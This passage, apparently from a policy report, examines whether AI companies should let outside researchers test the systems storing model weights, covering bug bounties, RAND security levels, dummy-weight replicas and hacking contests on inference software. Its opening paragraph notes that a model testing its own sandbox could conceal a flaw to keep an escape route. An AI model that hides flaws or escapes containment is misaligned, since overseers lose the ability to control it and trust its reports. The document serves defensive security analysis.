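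This matters for the weights because an escaped model might reach the cluster around it. But the tests start from inside a sandbox, so they do not cover an intruder using a stolen employee login. They also depend on the honesty of the tester, which is the model itself. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic thought the model would be somewhat likely to fail if it tried to break out, but only assuming that it had not consistently held back when looking for flaws. A model that concealed a flaw would leave itself a way out. An outside human tester could also miss flaws, but would not have this conflict of interest.

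No outsider is reported to have checked the reduction in standing access, the block on outgoing traffic or the sandbox tests. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, but it was to cover the incidents, not these measures. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports that, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

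### Who has tested what

The table covers the main testers named or described in public. "Not stated" means that the published accounts leave the question open.

| Tester | Company | What they tested or examined | Weight systems named? | Results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecterOps | OpenAI | Corporate, cloud and production environments | No | None known |
| CrowdStrike | OpenAI | What OpenAI's models did in its network in 2026 | Not stated | OpenAI's technical report; no separate report known |
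| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI | Monitoring of internal AI agents | Not in METR's short description | Yes |
| METR | Anthropic | Part of the agent monitoring and security systems | Not in METR's short description | Yes |
| Unnamed assessors | Anthropic | Cybersecurity measures | Not stated | Attestations on the Trust Center |
| CAISI | OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent | No | Summary by OpenAI |
| UK AISI | OpenAI | Safeguards against biological misuse | No | Summary by OpenAI |
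| CAISI and UK AISI | Anthropic | Models and their safeguards | Not stated | Summary by Anthropic |
| CAISI | Google | Models before release, under a 2026 agreement | Not stated | Not stated |
| METR | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Internal models and the risk that agents misbehave | Not stated | Yes |
| Anthropic's own models (inside testing) | Anthropic | Sandboxes for training and evaluation | No | Brief summary by Anthropic |
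| OpenAI's own models (inside testing) | OpenAI | Attack paths, permissions and network boundaries | Not stated | None known |

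## Arguments for and against opening weight systems to outside researchers

No public explanation is known from any of the three companies for keeping strangers away from the systems that hold model weights. But a case for the exclusion can rest on four premises, most of which are reconstructions from what the companies and security researchers have said or done on related matters:

1. A test on live systems could lose the weights for good and give real thieves cover. This is a reconstruction, though RAND (2024), a research organization with a long report on securing weights, does describe past leaks of models as irreversible.
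2. A program open to everyone cannot vet its participants. This is a reconstruction from the companies' habit of selecting testers for sensitive work.
3. Weight systems are not exposed to the internet, so there is no target to list. This too is a reconstruction, though OpenAI has said something close to the first half.
4. Bounties suit discrete flaws, while theft often works through people and configuration. OpenAI made the first point in 2023 about model behavior, and the second follows from RAND's list of ways to steal weights.

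Together, these arguments make a good case against letting the public attack the live systems, but a much weaker one against letting the public attack a copy that holds worthless files. Apple and Google have already offered the public something similar for other sensitive infrastructure.

### Losing the real weights

Staff can repair most mistakes made in an ordinary bounty, for example by restarting a website that a tester has crashed, but they cannot recall leaked weights. Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

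A public invitation would also make alarms harder to interpret. At present, staff who see a stranger listing checkpoint folders can assume the stranger is an attacker. Suppose a company opened its weight storage to public testing, and 200 testers and one thief each set off an alarm over the next year. Staff who had already investigated dozens of harmless alarms might be slow to cut off the thief, who could also claim to be a tester.

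Scheduled testing and output limits could partly remedy these problems. In kvmCTF, Google's contest to break out of a virtual machine, participants reserve time slots on a dedicated host (Google 2024). A company that used bookings for its weight systems could treat any activity outside the booked slots as an attack. It could also limit how much data leaves the system. For researchers who need to run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 570 years. But testers would also look for flaws in the limit, and one who got past it would be connected to the real weights without that protection. The experts RAND interviewed also disagreed strongly about how well output limits work and what they cost.

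The first premise therefore holds up well for live systems. The best reply is to give testers something else to attack.

### Vetting a crowd

In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a co-author of the RAND report calculates that if a company lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98% sure that each one won't leak them, the chance that none of them does is only a little over one in three. Bounties involve far more people, whom the company knows far less well. Google paid 747 researchers in 2025. If each had a 99.9% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one was dishonest would still be about 53%.

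Nevo's calculation is about people who already have access, though, while a bounty gives participants only permission to try to break in. A dishonest participant could have attacked the company without signing up, and mainly gains cover and, until someone notices, the protection of the safe harbor. The second premise is therefore a strong reason not to give strangers credentials for live systems, but a weaker reason not to let them attack from outside.

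Public hacking contests do some screening. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the Pwn2Own contests for the security company Trend Micro, requires contestants to register and name the company they represent, and it can refuse entries that break its rules. This screening would not reveal that a contestant worked for a foreign intelligence service. RAND recommends much more for employees with access to the weights, including extensive screening every six months. A company could screen a dozen testers this way, but not everyone who opens an account on a bounty site.

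If outside researchers test a replica of the weight system, the company has less need to know who they are, because a thief who broke in would gain nothing of value except knowledge of the flaw.

### Finding a target to list

In October 2023, OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models beyond itself and Microsoft. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as saying that it gave outsiders access to its most capable models through an API so that the weights "remain controlled". OpenAI was describing its security in general and did not mention bounties, but the statement suggests why a company might think it has no weight systems to list in a bounty's scope, since the public uses the API and has no direct access to the weights.

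The case against opening weight systems to outside researchers is plausible for checkpoint storage, which needs no public address, but less convincing for inference servers. RAND says commercial models have to be available online more or less constantly, which makes them hard to isolate. Even RAND's strictest set of protections, which calls for storing weights on a completely isolated network, makes an exception for production use. An inference server may have no public address, but it still processes text that strangers send. RAND's list of attack methods includes flaws in machine learning software and prompts that cause code to run. A company could therefore reward any API request that makes an inference server run the sender's code, without publishing the server's address.

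A company can also specify a starting point instead of an address. Participants in kvmCTF start inside a virtual machine that Google gives them. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* opened a bounty on the servers that handle some of Apple's AI requests, and one group of rewards is for attacks that start from a privileged position on the network.

Nevo recommends something similar for hired red teams. The company might give them the credentials that a capable attacker could probably get, a description of the defenses, and a few cards that each let the team pass one obstacle as if through an unknown software flaw. This help stands in for the months of work that such an attacker could put in, so if the team reaches the weights, the company cannot dismiss the result by saying that a real attacker would have lacked these advantages. A bounty could safely give strangers this head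 start on a replica, where the credentials would open nothing real, but not on a live system.

### People and configuration

RAND lists 38 ways to attack weight systems, in nine categories. Seven involve physical access, from planted devices to a military takeover. Five more work through people, including bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired, and RAND lists social engineering separately, under stolen credentials. A company could not sensibly pay the public to try these 13 methods, which make up about a third of the list. They don't necessarily account for a third of the danger, because some methods are far more common than others. But RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, so the fourth premise, that a bounty would miss something important, is correct.

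Configuration mistakes can be discrete flaws, contrary to the premise. If a storage folder has the wrong permissions, a researcher can point to it and an engineer can fix it. Apple offers up to $50,000 for reports of data exposed through a deployment or configuration issue in Private Cloud Compute, and OpenAI's 2023 bounty gave credit for reports that led to a configuration change. However, outsiders can find configuration mistakes only in systems they can see.

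RAND also warns that strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for gaps in another. Even a perfect bounty would not prevent bribery, and background checks do not address bugs in an inference server. A company therefore needs other tests besides a bounty, but that is no reason to exclude flaws a bounty could find.

### What Apple and Google offered

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the closest precedent for a public test of an AI company's servers. In October 2024, Apple gave anyone with a suitable Mac a virtual copy of the software that runs on each server. The copy includes a virtual version of the security chip and can answer prompts using demonstration models. Researchers can change the software, debug it and read the source code of some key components. Apple gave outside auditors and selected researchers access before the public release.

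Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs code with whatever privileges the attacker chooses, up to $250,000 for getting a user's request data out of the protected system, and up to $100,000 for running code that the system has not verified. None of the rewards is for taking a model. Apple designed the program to test its promises about users' privacy, but someone who could run code with any privileges on one of these servers could probably read the weights there too. Apple's post announced the program, so it contains no results.

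Google's kvmCTF tests a lower layer, KVM, which is the part of the Linux operating system that runs virtual machines. Cloud companies use KVM to separate customers who share a physical computer. Google set up a host running a single virtual machine, the guest, and challenged participants to attack the host from inside the guest using a previously unknown flaw. A successful attack yields a flag, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Google offered $250,000 for a full escape from the guest, $100,000 for writing to any part of the host's memory, $50,000 for reading any part of it and $20,000 for crashing the host.

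The kvmCTF contest has exposed a serious flaw called Januscape. It had gone unnoticed in Linux for 16 years, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (July 2026). Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) reports that Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered the flaw, says the kvmCTF exploit was based on it. KVM could keep using memory after releasing it, and actions inside a guest were enough to trigger the error. The attacker needs full control of the guest, which cloud customers normally have. The attacker could then run code on the host and take over every other guest on it, according to OODAloop's *New Januscape Linux flaw allows VM escape on Intel AMD devices*. Linux developers patched the flaw in June 2026.

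An attacker could have used Januscape against weights only if the machine holding them also ran virtual machines for outsiders. RAND recommends against such sharing at the third of its five security levels and above, but it is not publicly known whether the three companies follow that advice everywhere. Either way, Google learned of a way through one of the main barriers in cloud computing from a machine that held nothing valuable.

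### Contests on AI serving software

Hacking contests have come closer to covering the software that loads and runs models. Contestants prepare attacks in advance and demonstrate them on a fresh copy of the product, and the organizers pass the details to its maker.

One of the targets at Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2025 was NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which companies use to serve models to their users. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) reports three attempts on the first day. Two teams succeeded and earned $15,000 each, but they used bugs that NVIDIA already knew about and had not yet patched. A third team ran out of time. The successes still matter, because a thief could have used the same bugs before NVIDIA patched them.

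The organizers of the 2026 contest split AI into several categories. Contestants had to attack programs that run models locally from their own laptop over the contest network (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*). Attacks on NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives isolated programs access to the chips that run models, had to start inside a container and end with code running on the host. Amazon co-sponsored the event, which allowed the organizers to raise the prize for breaking Firecracker, which isolates workloads, to $100,000.

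Two of the three attempts on the Container Toolkit succeeded, according to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). Contestants also broke Ollama and LM Studio, which run models on a user's own machine. The Ollama attack would have given access to both the model and the computer running it. SecurityWeek lists rewards of $28,000 for Ollama and $40,000 for LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to models. Childs's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that the organizers paid a total of $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws, or about $27,600 each.

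The contest that came closest to model theft was zeroday.cloud, which the security company Wiz held in London in December 2025 with Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud as partners. Contestants succeeded in 11 of 13 attempts, mostly against databases. The two failures were against vLLM and Ollama. Wiz's *Zero‑Days in the Age of AI* (2025) says that such an exploit would have given attackers direct access to companies' private models, datasets and prompts. Both contestants ran out of time, which is weak evidence that the programs are secure, since an attack that is too slow or unreliable for a timed contest may still work for an attacker with more time.

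| Program | What outsiders attack | Rewards | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute bounty | Server software, with a virtual copy that runs demonstration models | Up to $1,000,000 | None in the launch announcement |
| Google kvmCTF | A lab host, from inside a virtual machine | Up to $250,000 | Januscape, a 16-year-old flaw |
| Pwn2Own Berlin, 2025 (first day only) | NVIDIA Triton, among other products | $15,000 for each of that day's two successful Triton attacks | Both used bugs NVIDIA already knew; a third attempt ran out of time |
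| Pwn2Own Berlin, 2026 | Ten AI products, among other targets | $40,000 for LiteLLM, $28,000 for Ollama | Two of three attacks on the Container Toolkit succeeded |
| zeroday.cloud, 2025 | Open-source cloud and AI software | $10,000 to $40,000 | 11 of 13 attempts succeeded; vLLM and Ollama held |

These results apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only to the extent that they use the same software. Ollama and LM Studio are mainly for people who run open models themselves, and a large developer probably serves its best models with its own software. A large cluster is more likely to use the Container Toolkit, at least if it has NVIDIA chips. None of the contests could test how a company connects its components or who has permission to use them.

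### Whether dummy weights would be enough

A company could combine these ideas by building a copy of its weight storage and a few inference servers, with the same software and permission settings. It would fill files of the right size and format with random numbers, hide a secret string in them, and pay anyone who returned the string. The inference servers could use a small open-weight model to answer prompts. The string would prove that someone had read a file, but not that they could have copied out two terabytes unnoticed. A second prize could require the whole file, which would also test the limits on outgoing traffic.

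Such a replica would work as well as the live system for finding flaws in the software and in the design of the permissions. A prompt that makes the inference program run an attacker's code will probably do so whether the memory holds real weights or random numbers. Similarly, a rule that gives too many programs access to storage will probably do so whatever the storage holds.

Other weaknesses exist only in the real system. An engineer may have left a second copy of the weights in a less secure place, and RAND lists finding such a copy as a separate attack method. An employee who changed teams may still have access. A replica would have neither problem at the start unless its builders put them there. Testing it would also not show whether the security staff would notice a theft at night, or whether one of them would take a bribe.

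Outsiders would also have to trust that the replica matched the original. Apple addresses this for its software by publishing the releases and keeping a log that researchers can check, with technical measures meant to ensure that its data centers run only that software. Even so, Apple had to adapt part of the system to run in a virtual machine, so a flaw in the original startup code might not appear in the copy. A developer without such a log could let its replica become better maintained than the original.

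The most serious objection is that a replica would give thieves somewhere to practice. A foreign intelligence service could study it for months, find a flaw and keep it secret. RAND's fourth security level also includes designating details of the weight security system as sensitive, which fits poorly with sharing a copy. However, from the third level up, RAND recommends assuming that an attacker may have spent more time researching the system than its developers have. If that is right, secrecy mostly handicaps honest researchers. A company that was still worried could offer the replica through a private program, which would exclude some people who might find flaws but let the company vet the rest.

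A company could also use dummy weights on its live system. RAND recommends honeypots, decoys that trigger an alarm when someone accesses them. The company could store a file of random numbers with a convincing name beside the real checkpoints, as the target for a commissioned red team. This would test the real permissions and alarms without requiring the team to open a real file. But the testers would be very close to the real weights, so this isn't suitable for the public.

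### What official texts expect

Official texts have not asked companies to let the public test weight systems. In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights. They separately promised to encourage outsiders to find and report problems in their AI systems, for example through bounties, contests or prizes. A company could keep both promises without letting outsiders test its weight systems. OpenAI's October 2023 statement, as quoted by VentureBeat, describes its work on protecting weights in almost the same words as the first commitment.

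All three companies have signed the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's security measures include bug bounties to encourage the public to test public-facing endpoints, where outsiders can already connect to a company's systems. It treats outside security reviews and red-teaming as separate measures. The current bounties fit the code's description fairly well, because an API is a public-facing endpoint and checkpoint storage should not be.

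RAND's report isn't a standard, and RAND says the benchmarks in it should inform security teams' decisions, not replace them. The benchmarks are still useful because they show which tests RAND thinks each level of protection needs. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| RAND security level | Attackers it should stop | Outside and adversarial tests it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Most professional opportunists | Bug bounties; a review and break-in test by an accredited outside organization |
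| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | A well-funded, elite external red team with access to design and code, which pays attention to the weights |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Automated and manual attempts to take the weights |

RAND mentions bounties in a single line at its second security level and does not say which systems they should cover. It adds test attacks on the weights only at the third level, and assigns them to a chosen team with inside knowledge. RAND therefore supports the view that a company needs more than a bounty, since it does not expect a system at the second level to stop organized criminals or insiders, but it does not support the idea that a good bounty must include weight systems.

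All three texts allow a public replica, but none requires one, so a company would have to decide for itself whether the extra findings were worth the cost.

### What a lack of reports proves

No bounty hunter has publicly reported gaining access to model weights at any of the three companies. This is reassuring only to the extent that poor protection would have made such a report likely.

A lack of public reports may be only weak evidence that an out-of-scope weight system is secure. Suppose 1,000 companies keep their weight systems out of scope. 500 are well protected, and 500 have a weakness that a skilled outsider could find. For each weak company, there is a 5% chance that someone discovers the weakness in a given year, perhaps by accident, and a 40% chance that a discovery becomes public. About 10 of the weak companies would then be the subject of a public report that year. Assuming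 no false reports, the other 990 companies would have none, and 490 of them would be weak. The absence of a report should therefore lower a reader's estimate that a particular company is weak only from 50% to 49.5%.

In general, let *p* be the reader's initial estimate that the system is weak, and *r* the chance that a weakness would have led to a public report. After a year of silence, the estimate should be

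*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

The next table applies this to three situations, starting from 50% each time. The chances of discovery and publication are illustrative guesses.

| Situation | Chance of discovery if weak | Chance of publication | *r* | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight systems out of scope | 5% | 40% | 2% | 49.5% |
| In scope, company controls publication | 60% | 50% | 30% | 41.2% |
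| Public replica, researchers free to publish | 60% | 90% | 54% | 31.5% |

The result for the first row doesn't depend much on the exact guesses. Outsiders sometimes go beyond the listed targets, as Cathedral did at Anthropic, and the public may hear about it. But even if *r* were 10%, five times as high, a lack of public reports would lower the estimate only from 50% to 47.4%. Lowering it to 10% would require an *r* of about 89%, which means about nine in ten serious weaknesses would have to end in a public report.

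The companies know a little more because they also see unpublished reports. If the chance of discovery is again 5%, a company that has received no report could lower its estimate to 48.7%.

Putting a system in scope would not by itself make a lack of bug reports informative, because researchers also have to choose to work on it. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo, 2025) lists the criteria a team used to choose targets for Pwn2Own, including how easily it could reproduce a target on its own machines. A weight system that outsiders could attack only over the internet, without a copy to study, would do poorly on that criterion. The 60% in the second row may therefore be too high.

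Applying the formula again for each further year of silence would also be a mistake, because the years are not independent. A flaw that researchers missed last year is probably hard to find, so they may well miss it again. Januscape remained for 16 years in code that anyone could read, and Google offered $250,000 for an escape of that kind during about the last two of those years.

A lack of known thefts offers little reassurance. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. A state that had copied a company's weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the company might not know about the theft.
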